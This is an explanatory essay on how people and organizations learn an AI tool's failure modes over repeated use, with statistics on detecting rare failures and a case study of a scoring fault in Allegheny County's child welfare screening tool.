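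Interviews are limited because they show what the experts believed they did, and someone who overrides a system out of habit can usually find a good reason afterwards. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), combines these interviews with controlled experiments, including a delivery-planning task that people did in four sessions over two weeks. Trust and reliance were related but developed differently over time. Early experiences sometimes anchored people's behavior, so they relied on the AI too much or too little for a while. As people became more familiar with an AI system, they became more tolerant of its errors, which Kahr notes may not always be appropriate. A planner who no longer minds a system's known faults may have learned to work around them or may simply have stopped reacting to them.

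### People who use language models for weeks or months

Studies that follow people using language models at work are only beginning to appear, and most measure opinions. In 2025, the North Carolina Department of Transportation gave about 175 employees access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh surveyed them before they got access and again in the eighth week, and analyzed 124 people's answers in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026). Employees had first taken a one- to two-hour course, and received further training every week.

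On average, employees found Copilot less useful than they had expected, but their trust in it and their intention to use it hardly changed. Many people's views changed more than these averages suggest. The researchers divided people into three groups by their first answers. By week eight, 68% of the most enthusiastic group had moved to a less enthusiastic one, and 40% of the skeptics had moved up to the middle group.

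Some of this movement toward the middle would have happened even without experience using Copilot. People who give unusually high ratings on one survey tend to give more ordinary ones on the next, because their first answers partly reflected a good mood or a generous reading of the questions. The reverse is true of people who start with unusually low ratings. Without a comparison group that answered both surveys but didn't get Copilot, there is no way to tell how much of the change came from using it.

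Employees' use of Copilot for communication and summarizing stayed fairly stable, while their use of it for data, charts and presentations declined. They may have discovered which tasks Copilot did badly, which would be a rough knowledge of its failure modes. They may also have found those features slow, or had few charts to make. Fewer employees worried about accuracy at the end than at the beginning, which could mean that they had learned to catch Copilot's errors or that they had stopped looking for them. We can't tell from the surveys which explanations are right, because nobody measured how often Copilot was wrong or what employees did about it.

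Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which The Greek Courier (2026) republished, compares users of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming, by how long they have had an account. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. New users let the agent work without asking them to approve each action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rose with experience.

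Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve every step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. That would be a move toward calibrated reliance, but there are simpler explanations for both trends. A user who doesn't approve steps in advance has to interrupt to change anything. Experienced users also set more ambitious tasks, and people who had bad results early on may have quit. The figures don't show whether users interrupted when the agent was actually going wrong.

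The results of a month-long experiment are more concerning. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tracked how people talked to an AI system that helped them judge misinformation. People judged misinformation better while they had its help. Over four weeks, their agreement with the AI in these conversations rose from 21% or 23% (the paper gives both figures) to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. People questioned the AI more in the second week than at the start, but by the fourth week the increase had partly faded and was no longer statistically significant.

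Agreeing more often with an assistant that is usually right can be reasonable, and the conversation measures don't distinguish its good arguments from its bad ones. But the experiment casts doubt on whether people will become better reasoners just by working with such a system. After a month of conversations, participants showed no measurable improvement in their unaided reasoning, even though each session had immediate benefits.

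People who use the same tool can also change their trust in it in opposite directions. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Among those whose trust had risen at first, 48.6% trusted it more after completing a project and 40.0% trusted it less. An average would have shown little change. Both groups may have learned from the project, since students who met different errors may have had good reasons to reach different conclusions.

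### When does experience teach?

Experience teaches people about a tool's errors when they find out soon, clearly and often whether the tool was right. Wang and Baiocchi make a version of this condition explicit. In one of their mathematical models, users follow a tool less after each error, and the model works only if they can tell that the tool was wrong before they make their next decision. Many real tools fail this condition, for different reasons:

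| Error | When the user can find out | What may hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control doesn't slow down for a stopped truck | Within seconds | The driver is looking elsewhere |
| A language model leaves an important point out of a summary | When someone reads the original document | The summary reads well without it |
| A scheduling tool recommends poor working hours | At the end of the shift | The worker doesn't know how other hours would have gone |
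| A forecasting aid gives 80% to events that happen 65% of the time | After many forecasts, perhaps months later | Any single outcome is compatible with the forecast |

Cases like the summary in the second row are common with AI reasoning aids. The evidence of the error exists from the start, but a user sees it only if she does the reading the tool was supposed to save her. De Jong notes that the fluent explanations of language models can make wrong outputs seem credible, which gives the user even less reason to check.

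*Missing Pieces* (2024) is a study of 51 gig drivers who used an AI tool that recommended when to work. Drivers' trust in the tool, and their willingness to plan with it, depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were, and they could form an opinion about that because they worked the hours themselves. But a driver who follows the recommended schedule learns only about that schedule. If Tuesday evening goes well, she still doesn't know whether Wednesday would have gone better. Many important decisions have the same problem. A doctor who sends a patient home on a tool's advice may never learn what a further test would have shown, and a child welfare worker who screens out a report may never hear of the family again.

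Forecasts are harder still to judge, because even complete feedback is noisy. Suppose an aid gives an 80% chance to events that happen 65% of the time. There is about a one-in-four chance that at least eight of the first ten will happen, which would make the aid look at least as good as advertised. If outcomes arrive once a month, a user could spend ten months collecting that misleading record. Judging the aid by one striking success or failure would be even less reliable.

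To learn from feedback, users also need the tool's errors to follow a pattern they can recognize. In the assembly-line experiment by Bansal and colleagues, workers saw the consequence of every decision but still had trouble when the AI's errors were scattered. Real users must also decide which of a case's many features mattered. When a delivery arrives late, a planner has to work out whether the plan, the traffic or the loading dock was to blame. If she guesses wrong, more experience may only make her more confident in a false rule.

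Some people don't learn even from excellent feedback. De Jong describes a study in which Riedl and Bogert (2026) tracked chess players who could ask an AI for feedback on their games. A chess program can assess every move immediately and far more accurately than the player, so few settings are better for learning. Some players improved and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to engage with the feedback. An organization that shows its staff outcomes quickly also has to give them time and a reason to think about what those outcomes mean.

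### Separating the effects of repeated use

If staff make better decisions after six months with a tool, the improvement may have come from the tool itself, from getting used to it, or from six more months on the job. Wang and Baiocchi propose a way to separate these influences. They compare people who are working at the same time but have different histories with the tool. In this invented example, four groups of doctors each decide 100 similar cases in the same month:

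| Group | Used the tool before this month? | Has the tool this month? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had it | No | No | 70 |
| First-time users | No | Yes | 78 |
| Long-term users | Yes | Yes | 74 |
| Former users | Yes | No | 67 |

The immediate effect is the tool's effect on first-time users, which is 78 − 70, or 8 more correct decisions. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, which is 74 − 78, or 4 fewer. Their sum is the global effect, 74 − 70 = 4, which compares always having the tool with never having it. The skilling effect is how past use has changed people's unaided judgment. Here it is 67 − 70, or 3 fewer correct decisions, so these doctors have lost some skill.

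A trial that measured only the global effect would correctly report that the tool helps, but it would not show that half of the initial benefit had disappeared. Wang and Baiocchi suggest responding with regular refresher training, or by showing the tool's advice only on cases where it is likely to help. If a tool instead does harm at first and users then learn to benefit from it, Wang and Baiocchi recommend that users get through the early period in realistic practice sessions before they use the tool on real cases.

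The comparison with first-time users in the same month matters because doctors gain experience over time and winter patients differ from summer ones. A hospital that compares its doctors' results in January and July will mix these changes with the effect of getting used to the tool. The long-term studies of Copilot users and car owners have this weakness. Shoghli and colleagues, for example, had no group of employees who first received Copilot in week eight.

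Users can show a positive habituation effect without having learned a tool's failure modes, because agreeing more often with a mostly accurate tool is enough to produce one. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and months of use make someone ten percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. She will make nine more correct decisions when the tool is right and catch one fewer of its errors, a habituation effect of plus eight. Comparing her with first-time users on the types of case the tool tends to get wrong would show whether she had learned where it fails.

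A common trial design can also hide some of the benefit of learning. In many trials, researchers decide at random for each case whether the user will see the tool's advice. Wang and Baiocchi work out what would happen in such a trial if users gradually learned to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. If the advice appeared in half of the cases, the trial would in the long run detect only half of the benefit of that learning, because users would have had only half the exposure they would get in normal use.

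Their alternative is to give some people the tool throughout, never give it to others, and have the rest start or stop using it at different times. This design can estimate all four effects, but it requires many participants. In one set of simulations, using the tool gradually made people more inclined to agree with it. When this change was 20 percentage points, the new design needed about 175 participants to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization did. When the change was ten points, it needed more than 800.

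Few organizations have that many people making the same kind of decision. A smaller one could still introduce a tool to different teams in different months and compare the teams on the same cases. Comparing new hires with long-term users is a rougher alternative, because new hires are also new to the job. The organization would need to know how they decide without the tool before attributing any difference to it.

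## How many uses does it take before a rare failure is seen?

People can learn about a failure from experience only after it happens, and a rare failure can take years to happen to any one person. At a hypothetical company, each analyst uses an AI reasoning aid ten times a week to summarize financial reports. Once in 500 uses, on average, the aid misreads a table whose units change partway down.

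### The discovery formula

If a tool fails in a share *p* of uses, any single use goes well with probability 1 − *p*. When uses are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely, the chance that *n* uses all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a tool fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* uses reaches 95% when (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 0.05. Solving for *n* gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A failure that occurs once in 500 uses takes about 1,500 uses to find with 95% probability, or 150 weeks for one analyst who uses the tool ten times a week.

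Luck makes a large difference to how soon an analyst sees a rare failure. If a failure occurs on average once in 500 uses, an analyst who uses the tool 500 times, which takes about a year, has only a 63% chance of seeing it. If 50 analysts work for that year without telling each other what they find, about 18 will never see the failure, another 18 will see it once, and the rest will see it more than once.

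Doctors use the same rule in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advise surgeons who have seen no case of a complication in *n* patients to take 3/*n*, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, as the maximum risk, provided *n* is above 30. So an analyst with 500 trouble-free uses can rule out only failure rates above one in 167, which is three times the aid's true rate.

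The 3/*n* figure is an upper bound on the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a best guess can lead to poor decisions. Suppose an old aid failed ten times in 1,000 uses, or 1% of the time, and a new one has not failed in 100 uses. The new aid's upper bound is 3%. A manager who treats that as its expected failure rate will keep the old aid, although the new one may well be better. The paper recommends combining the record with other knowledge, which here could include experience with similar tools.

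A clean record is also weaker evidence when the failure is rarer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers someone who thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 trials or once in 2,000. Kaur calculates that after 520 trials without a failure, this person would still give the higher rate a 44% chance.

### Fifty analysts and what they report

Fifty analysts who make 500 uses a week between them can pool the experience of 1,500 uses in three weeks if they recognize every failure and tell one another. If they recognize only a share *r* of failures and report only a share *q* of those, the organization hears about the failure in a share *prq* of uses. It then needs about 3/(*prq*) uses for a 95% chance of at least one report.

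| Who is looking, and what they pass on | How often a failure becomes known | Uses needed | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst who recognizes every failure | 1 in 500 uses | 1,500 | 150 |
| 50 analysts who recognize and report every failure | 1 in 500 uses | 1,500 | 3 |
| 50 analysts who recognize one failure in five and report all of those | 1 in 2,500 uses | 7,500 | 15 |
| 50 analysts who recognize one failure in five and report one in five of those | 1 in 12,500 uses | 37,500 | 75 |

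During those 75 weeks, the aid will fail about 75 times. On average, analysts will recognize 15 of these failures and report three.

With these losses, 50 analysts learn only twice as fast as one attentive analyst. Either adding another 50 or persuading the existing ones to report two in five of the errors they recognize would cut the wait to about 38 weeks.

A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a list of failures is complete. At the rates in the bottom row, the organization has about a 14% chance of receiving no reports for 50 weeks, even though the aid fails about 50 times in that period. Recognition rates can also differ widely between failures, which an average can hide. Analysts may notice nearly every garbled sentence but never notice an omission from a summary. If nobody can recognize a failure, *r* is zero and pooling more uses won't reveal it.

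### When uses are not independent

These waiting times are underestimates if failures come in clusters. Suppose all the troublesome tables come from clients who send ten such reports at once. One failure in 500 uses then means an average of one batch of ten failures in 5,000 uses. The 50 analysts would need about 15,000 uses, or 30 weeks, for a 95% chance of meeting a batch, even if they recognize and report every failure.

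Analysts' work can also overlap. If all 50 summarize the same ten reports each week, and the aid makes the same mistakes for all of them, their 500 uses cover only ten different reports. The group will need 150 weeks, as long as one analyst working alone. The overlap still helps, because 50 people are more likely than one to recognize an error.

Some failures depend on conditions that may not occur for years. If a forecasting aid fails in recessions, a million uses in a period of growth won't reveal it. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), a paper on using software's good record to argue that it is safe, describes a fault that was there from the start but caused a failure only when someone typed an unusual sequence of keystrokes. It also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which used guidance software from the earlier Ariane 4. Ariane 5 accelerated faster sideways, and its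 main and backup computers both crashed. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have ruled this out, because none had tested the software under those conditions.

An organization's list of failures can therefore be nearly complete only for the conditions in which people have used the tool, so the log should record what kinds of cases and periods it covers. A thousand uses spread over a year will usually reveal more failures than a thousand in one month.

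As with the gig drivers' schedules, people often see only the outcome of the option they chose. Suppose the aid recommends which tips the analysts should investigate. If the analysts distrust its recommendations on anonymous tips and follow only one in ten, they will take ten times as long to learn whether their distrust is justified. They could find good tips that the aid missed by investigating a random one in 20 of the tips they drop on its advice, though this would take 20 times as many uses as investigating every dropped tip.

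### Why one sighting is not a pattern

An analyst who catches the aid misreading a table doesn't yet know the failure mode. The report might have been scanned, written in Japanese, about a bank, and more than 100 pages long, with a table whose units change. Any combination of these five features could be the condition under which the aid fails, or none of them might matter, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible descriptions of the failure mode. If the aid then fails on another report that shares only three of the features, and both errors have the same cause, 2³ = 8 descriptions remain.

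Waiting for a second failure is slow, because it takes about 4.7/*p* uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least two. That is roughly 2,370 uses when the failure rate is one in 500. A single analyst would need about 237 weeks. The 50 analysts together would need less than five weeks if they recognized and reported every failure, but more than two years at the lowest reporting rate in the table.

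Trying similar cases on purpose is much faster. If the aid misreads half of all tables with changing units, an analyst who tries five more such tables has a 97% chance of seeing at least one more error. If the aid reads all five correctly, the analyst can test the other features. A single reported error is therefore worth following up at once, but an organization that made a rule from it without further testing could end up checking every Japanese report for no reason.

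A single failure also gives little information about how common the problem is. In Kaur's comparison, one failure in 520 trials raises the probability that the model fails once in 1,000 trials, rather than once in 2,000, from 50% to only 61%. But if someone can reproduce the failure, it proves that the tool can fail that way, and no number of uses without a failure could disprove this.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

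An organization can estimate how much its list is missing from the failures it has seen only once. The method, called Good–Turing estimation, was first published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953 and developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't yet recorded. For failures, the formula is

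chance that the next use reveals a new type of failure ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in *n* uses.

A type of failure with rate *p* appears exactly once in *n* uses with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. For a rare failure, this is almost the same as *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that it stays hidden for *n* uses and then appears in the next one. Summing over all types gives the formula.

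Suppose that after 1,500 uses, the analysts' log looks like this:

| Times seen | Types of failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 6 | 6 |
| Twice | 3 | 6 |
| Three times or more | 5 | 48 |
| Total | 14 | 60 |

The estimate is 6/1,500, or one use in 250. At 500 uses a week, the analysts should expect about two new types of failure over the next week, so their list is unfinished. But the aid fails in 4% of uses overall and in an unlisted way in only about 0.4%, so the list already covers about nine in ten failures.

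*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a related formula from ecology. The formula estimates the number of types still missing as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of types seen twice. Here it gives 6²/(2 × 3) = 6, so the list would contain 14 of about 20 types.

Böhme tried these methods on a program that searches for software bugs by feeding an image-processing library millions of random inputs. Each new path that an input took through the library's code counted as a new species. After 12 hours, the search had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, but the Good–Turing estimate implied that another would turn up about every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the search had found a new path only 31 seconds earlier, but the estimated wait for the next one had grown to 15 minutes. The time since the last discovery was misleading both times, so a list of failures may be incomplete even if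 nothing new has come up lately.

The estimates of how many paths remained were less reliable. The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths, and the 24-hour figures imply about 5,200. After a week, the search had found 5,392 and seemed almost finished. The bug-finding program chooses new inputs partly based on the results of earlier ones, so its inputs are not independent. Böhme found that the estimates generally improved as the search went on.

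A log of a few weeks gives only a rough estimate of how much is missing. By chance, the analysts' log could easily have had three or ten types that appeared only once, instead of six, which would put the estimate anywhere from one use in 500 to one in 150. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for the method that holds whatever the true pattern of failures. For 1,500 uses, it guarantees only that the estimate is within about 13 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. The 50 analysts would need about 257,000 uses, or roughly ten years, to narrow that margin to one point. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case.

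The estimate also depends on how people sort failures into types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that treating paraphrases as separate items inflates the number of items seen once. If the six one-time failures in the log were three failures, each seen twice and described differently by different analysts, *f*₁ would be zero, and so would the estimate. In Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line experiment, the worker who learned about small red circles and small blue circles separately would have logged one type of failure as two.

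*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives one definition that counts a failure as new only if the existing safeguards against earlier failures would not deal with it. An analyst could use this definition to sort failures by asking whether any existing check would have caught the error, which is easier to settle than whether two errors are alike.

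After seeing a type of failure only once, an organization can list it but may not yet know when it occurs. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing reasoning to situations that have come up too few times to be reliable guides. In the analysts' log, the chance that the next use produces a failure they have seen exactly once is about 2*f*₂/*n*, or 0.4%. Adding the 0.4% for unseen types gives a total of 0.8%, so about one use in 125 will produce a failure they have seen at most once before.

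These estimates exclude failures that people don't recognize or report. They predict what will be added to the log, so a careless team could have a short log, few failures recorded only once, and a reassuringly low estimate.

### Most faults are rare, but most failures are not

In 1984, Ed Adams published a study of nine of IBM's most widely used software products, based on several years of failure reports that he had traced to their causes. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reprint his results, which group faults by how often a user would run into each one. Combining neighboring groups gives:

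| Years of use per failure from one fault | Share of all faults | Share of failures that users meet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 to 5,000 | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 158 to 500 | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 to 50 | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 1.58 to 5 | 1.4% | 53.7% |

A third of the faults were in the rarest group, where each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. No single customer could expect to see such a fault, but among 5,000 customers it would appear about once a year. The true share of very rare faults was probably higher, because the data included only faults that had caused at least one reported failure. Language models can have the same problem on a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests.

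Adams's results suggest that an organization can miss most of a tool's failure modes and still know the ones that cause most of its errors. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, calculate that removing more than 60% of the faults in IBM's products could reduce the failure rate by less than 3%. But the table shows how often failures occur, not how much harm they do. If a child welfare tool overlooks one rare kind of danger, that failure may do more damage than all its common ones. The percentages also may not apply to an AI reasoning aid, because its failure modes may be distributed differently from software faults.

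A short list of known failures can also mean that nobody has looked very hard. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a large commercial system in which testers found almost all the pre-release faults in parts that later caused almost no trouble. They suggest that testers had examined those parts thoroughly, while the parts with few recorded faults may have had little testing. Likewise, the team with the longest list of a tool's failures may understand it best.

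An organization has to record how often people use a tool, as well as how often it fails, to know whether the tool is reliable or just rarely used. Jones (2020) writes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that most data on software faults lack usage counts. Adams had them because IBM charged its customers by machine use.

### How complete is complete enough?

An organization that checks its estimate every week and stops looking once it gets a low figure will often stop too soon, because each check could produce a low figure by luck. If each check had a 5% chance of being falsely reassuring and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false reassurance in ten checks would be about 40%. Weekly checks of a growing log overlap, so the real chance is lower than 40%, but still above 5%. Li and colleagues developed an upper limit for the chance of a new failure, and this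 limit stays valid however often an organization checks it. On records of AI coding agents, it was tighter than a simple Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checks.

A simpler option is to freeze the list, decide in advance on a number of further uses, and see whether an unlisted failure appears. If none appears in 1,500 uses, the rule of three puts the combined rate of all unlisted failures below one in 500, with 95% confidence. This holds only if analysts recognize and report every such failure. If only one in 25 reaches the log, the upper limit rises to one in 20.

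Whether one in 500 is low enough depends on how long the organization plans to rely on the list and how much harm an unexpected failure would do. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) discusses the same problem for aircraft. A new aircraft type might make about a thousand test flights before certification, far too few to justify confidence in the hundreds of millions of flights it may make if it is successful. But the test flights can support confidence in a small fleet for six months, and that experience can then support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six.

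The 50 analysts will make 13,000 uses in six months, so a limit of one in 500 allows for as many as 26 unlisted failures on average. That may be acceptable for summaries that someone else will check, but not for advice that goes straight to a client. Lowering the limit to one unlisted failure in six months would take 39,000 uses, or 78 weeks, without an unlisted failure, and the developer may well replace the aid before then.

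## How does what users notice become something the organization knows?

An organization learns from what a user notices only if someone recognizes a problem with the tool, reports it, tests it and records it where later staff will find it. If the first user works around the problem without reporting it, the process can stop there, and the organization can go on believing for years that the tool works.

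The most closely studied example is the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A fault distorted the hotline's risk scores until two and a half years after they were introduced, and the staff partly made up for it without knowing it existed.

### A fault behind the scores

When someone reports suspected neglect in Allegheny County, a call screener notes the allegations, looks the family up in county databases and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, screeners have also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives most reports a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. The county's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use and the first of its kind in child welfare.

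The first version of the tool predicted whether each child would enter foster care within two years and whether someone would report the family again. Screeners saw only the highest score for any child in the report. If a foster care score reached 18, the county's rules called for an investigation unless a supervisor decided otherwise.

The model used county records, including a family's earlier contact with child welfare services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that some of the live database queries wrongly returned zero. The model therefore treated some families as having less history than they had. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, say the fault was fixed in February 2019 and note that screeners did not know about it, although they could look up the correct records themselves.

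Researchers describe the size of the problem differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that most displayed scores were equal or close to the ones the model would have given with correct inputs. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), two of whom helped build the tool, write in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports. But Cheng and Chouldechova found that displayed scores were too low more often than they were right, and averaged about one point below the corrected scores. Not all of that gap comes from the fault, because the corrected scores also reflect later changes to a case, such as a different person becoming the alleged perpetrator.

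### Good decisions can hide a fault

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared reports that had similar displayed scores but different corrected ones. If staff had simply followed the display, they would have investigated these reports at the same rate. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they did not:

| | Displayed score was too low | Displayed score was right or too high |
|---|---|---|
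| Staff chose to investigate | Almost 60% | About 30% |
| After investigating, the county opened a case or provided services | More than half | 15% |

The second row suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile. Investigators do not see the score, as Rittenhouse and colleagues point out, so they were not simply agreeing with it. But nobody investigated the rejected reports, so the table can't show how many children in danger the staff missed.

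Staff did much less to correct scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated these reports about as often as correctly scored ones. When the tool called for a mandatory investigation, they investigated 66% of all cases and 57% of those where the corrected score would not have required it. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may find an underestimated danger easier to recognize, or may worry more about missing a child at risk than about an unnecessary investigation.

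None of this required anyone to notice that a score was wrong. In a hypothetical case, a mother has three earlier reports, which the faulty query counts as zero, so the tool displays a 9 instead of a 16. The screener reads about the three reports in the database, hears worrying details on the phone and recommends an investigation. The screener's decision protects the child, but in the county's records it looks like an ordinary disagreement with a low score. She has no reason to suspect a fault, because the tool shows her only the score, not its inputs, and a low score could have many innocent explanations.

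Cheng and Chouldechova's regression results fit this account. Among reports with the same displayed score, those whose score was too low were 27 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The difference fell to 12 points when the researchers controlled for the month, the supervisor and details such as the allegations and the children's ages. The remaining 12 points presumably reflect what screeners heard on the call or read in the databases, which a careful person would consider whether or not the score looked odd.

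The fault was much easier to see across many reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated each input from the county's records and compared how often it was zero in live use and in the recalculated data. A screener working through one family at a time could not have made this comparison, but anyone with access to both sets of numbers could have made it without asking a screener.

Even a user who spots an error may not report it. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson observed nurses in nine hospitals for *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003) and found that the nurses usually dealt with a patient's immediate need but seldom pursued the cause of the problem. A nurse who runs out of clean linen can take some from another ward. Her patient gets a clean bed, but the other ward may run short, and nobody asks why the linen ran out. Working around a tool's faulty score also leaves the cause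 unexamined. Better workarounds reduce the damage from the fault, so managers have less reason to look for it.

Screeners also had little chance to learn from the outcomes of their decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that, before the tool arrived, screeners did not find out what happened to the families whose reports they had accepted or rejected, except in the very rare cases when a child died. If this was still true after the tool arrived, a screener who overruled a low score would almost never have learned whether she was right.

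### Did experienced screeners do better?

Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether some screeners compensated for the fault better than others. They divided the hotline's 76 screeners into three groups and estimated how much more likely each group was to recommend an investigation when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct. These estimates exclude reports with a mandatory investigation:

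| Group | Screeners | Share of reports handled | Increase when the score was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior: at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 after | 11 | 41% | 13.8 points |
| Junior: started after the tool arrived, at least 300 reports | 16 | 34% | 14.8 points |
| Temporary: everyone else | 49 | 25% | 14.0 points |

The three groups were almost equally good at compensating. Given the margins of error, senior and junior screeners could differ by up to about six points, but not much more. For reports with a mandatory investigation, supervisors seemed somewhat more willing to overrule an inflated score when a senior screener had handled the case, but the difference could be due to chance.

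This result leaves open whether people learn from using the tool for longer, because the groups differ mainly in whether the screeners had done the job before the tool arrived. A junior screener in her second month with the tool counts the same as one in her second year, and senior screeners had used it for no longer than some of their junior colleagues. To see whether people improved with use, researchers would have to follow the same screeners over time. Cheng and Chouldechova also had no reliable record of which children were at risk, so they could measure how decisions changed but not whether the decisions were good.

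The similarity between the groups helps answer a question that De-Arteaga and colleagues left open. They suspected that screeners could compensate because they had learned to read the records before any score existed, and wondered whether newcomers could do the same. The junior screeners had never worked at the hotline without the tool, yet they compensated just as well. If screeners compensated by reading the file, they needed skill at judging families but no special knowledge of the tool. Newcomers may also have learned the habit from senior colleagues in the same office, in which case it might not last after those colleagues leave.

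There was one sign that junior screeners relied on the tool more than senior ones. Each additional point on the displayed score made a junior screener about 1.1 percentage points more likely to recommend an investigation, compared with 0.8 percentage points for a senior screener.

### Guessing scores and comparing notes

About five years after the tool was introduced, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the hotline office twice to watch people use it. They observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) reports that most of these workers knew very little about how the tool produced its scores. They remembered some basic training in how to run it, and one screener asked the interviewer what information it used.

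The workers had taught themselves what they could about the tool. Before running it, screeners read a family's history and guessed the score, sometimes as an informal game. They worked in an open-plan office, so they overheard each other's cases and discussed scores that surprised them. A worker could also test how much a relative's record mattered by running the score without that relative, then adding the relative and running it again.

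This last method is a real test because only one thing changes between the two runs. But its results are easy to misread. The display shows only the highest score for any child in the report, so a change that affects only another child's score won't appear. Each of the 20 scores also covers a range of risk, so the same added risk could raise one family's score and leave another's unchanged.

Kawakami and colleagues compared what workers believed with the developers' published description of the model, which by then was in its second version:

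| What workers believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people in a report raise the score | Correct for parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims, but a larger number of children lowered it |
| More contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct. Juvenile probation raised it, some mental health records lowered it slightly, and welfare benefits no longer counted |
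| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong since 2018 |

Workers had the general pattern right but sometimes applied it too broadly. They could not find out how much each factor mattered, and Kawakami and colleagues could not establish how accurate the workers' impressions were. Some workers also thought the tool gave higher scores to poor families and families of color, but could not tell whether race and income affected the score directly or through other records.

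Experience corrected some mistakes. One screener told the researchers that allegations made no difference to the score, then added two allegations to an existing case and saw the score rise. Workers learned less from other surprises. One supervisor ran the tool again and saw a score fall from 14 to 7, though nothing she could see had changed. The cause could have been a fault or a change in a database, and someone with access to the system's logs might have found out which. She and some colleagues took such episodes simply as a reason to distrust the tool.

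A screener who knows the inputs well enough to guess every score still doesn't know the tool's failure modes, because she can't tell whether a score is right without learning what happened to the child. The workers did have ideas about where the tool went wrong. They thought, for instance, that parents in a custody dispute could raise a family's score by repeatedly reporting each other, and that the score could be too high if it included a father who had no contact with the child. Both ideas are plausible, since the model counted earlier reports and had no data on who saw whom. But nobody had checked whether scores were less accurate for such families.

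### When workers' doubts reached the developers

The suspicion about custody disputes did reach the tool's developers. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain why the second version no longer predicted whether someone would report the family again. High scores on that prediction could reflect custody disputes, and screening staff increasingly felt that these calls did not need an investigation. The developers also compared scores with children's hospital records for injuries and found that this prediction added nothing to the one about foster care. It also tended to overrepresent Black children.

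The second version also used the type of allegation, which the first had not. Kawakami and colleagues describe this change as a response to workers' wishes. In both cases, users' views helped change the tool's design, and for the custody disputes an independent check supported their view.

The county had learned from its hotline staff, but it did not make sure that they all knew what had changed. Years after the developers had added allegations to the model, some workers still believed that allegations hardly counted, and some still thought that welfare benefits counted.

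In April 2019, two months after the repair, the tool's developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, published their report on the second version. In the main text, they correct an earlier overestimate of the first version's accuracy but do not mention the miscalculated inputs. The public learned about those from researchers with whom the county had shared its data. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county's openness, which they say is much rarer than such faults.

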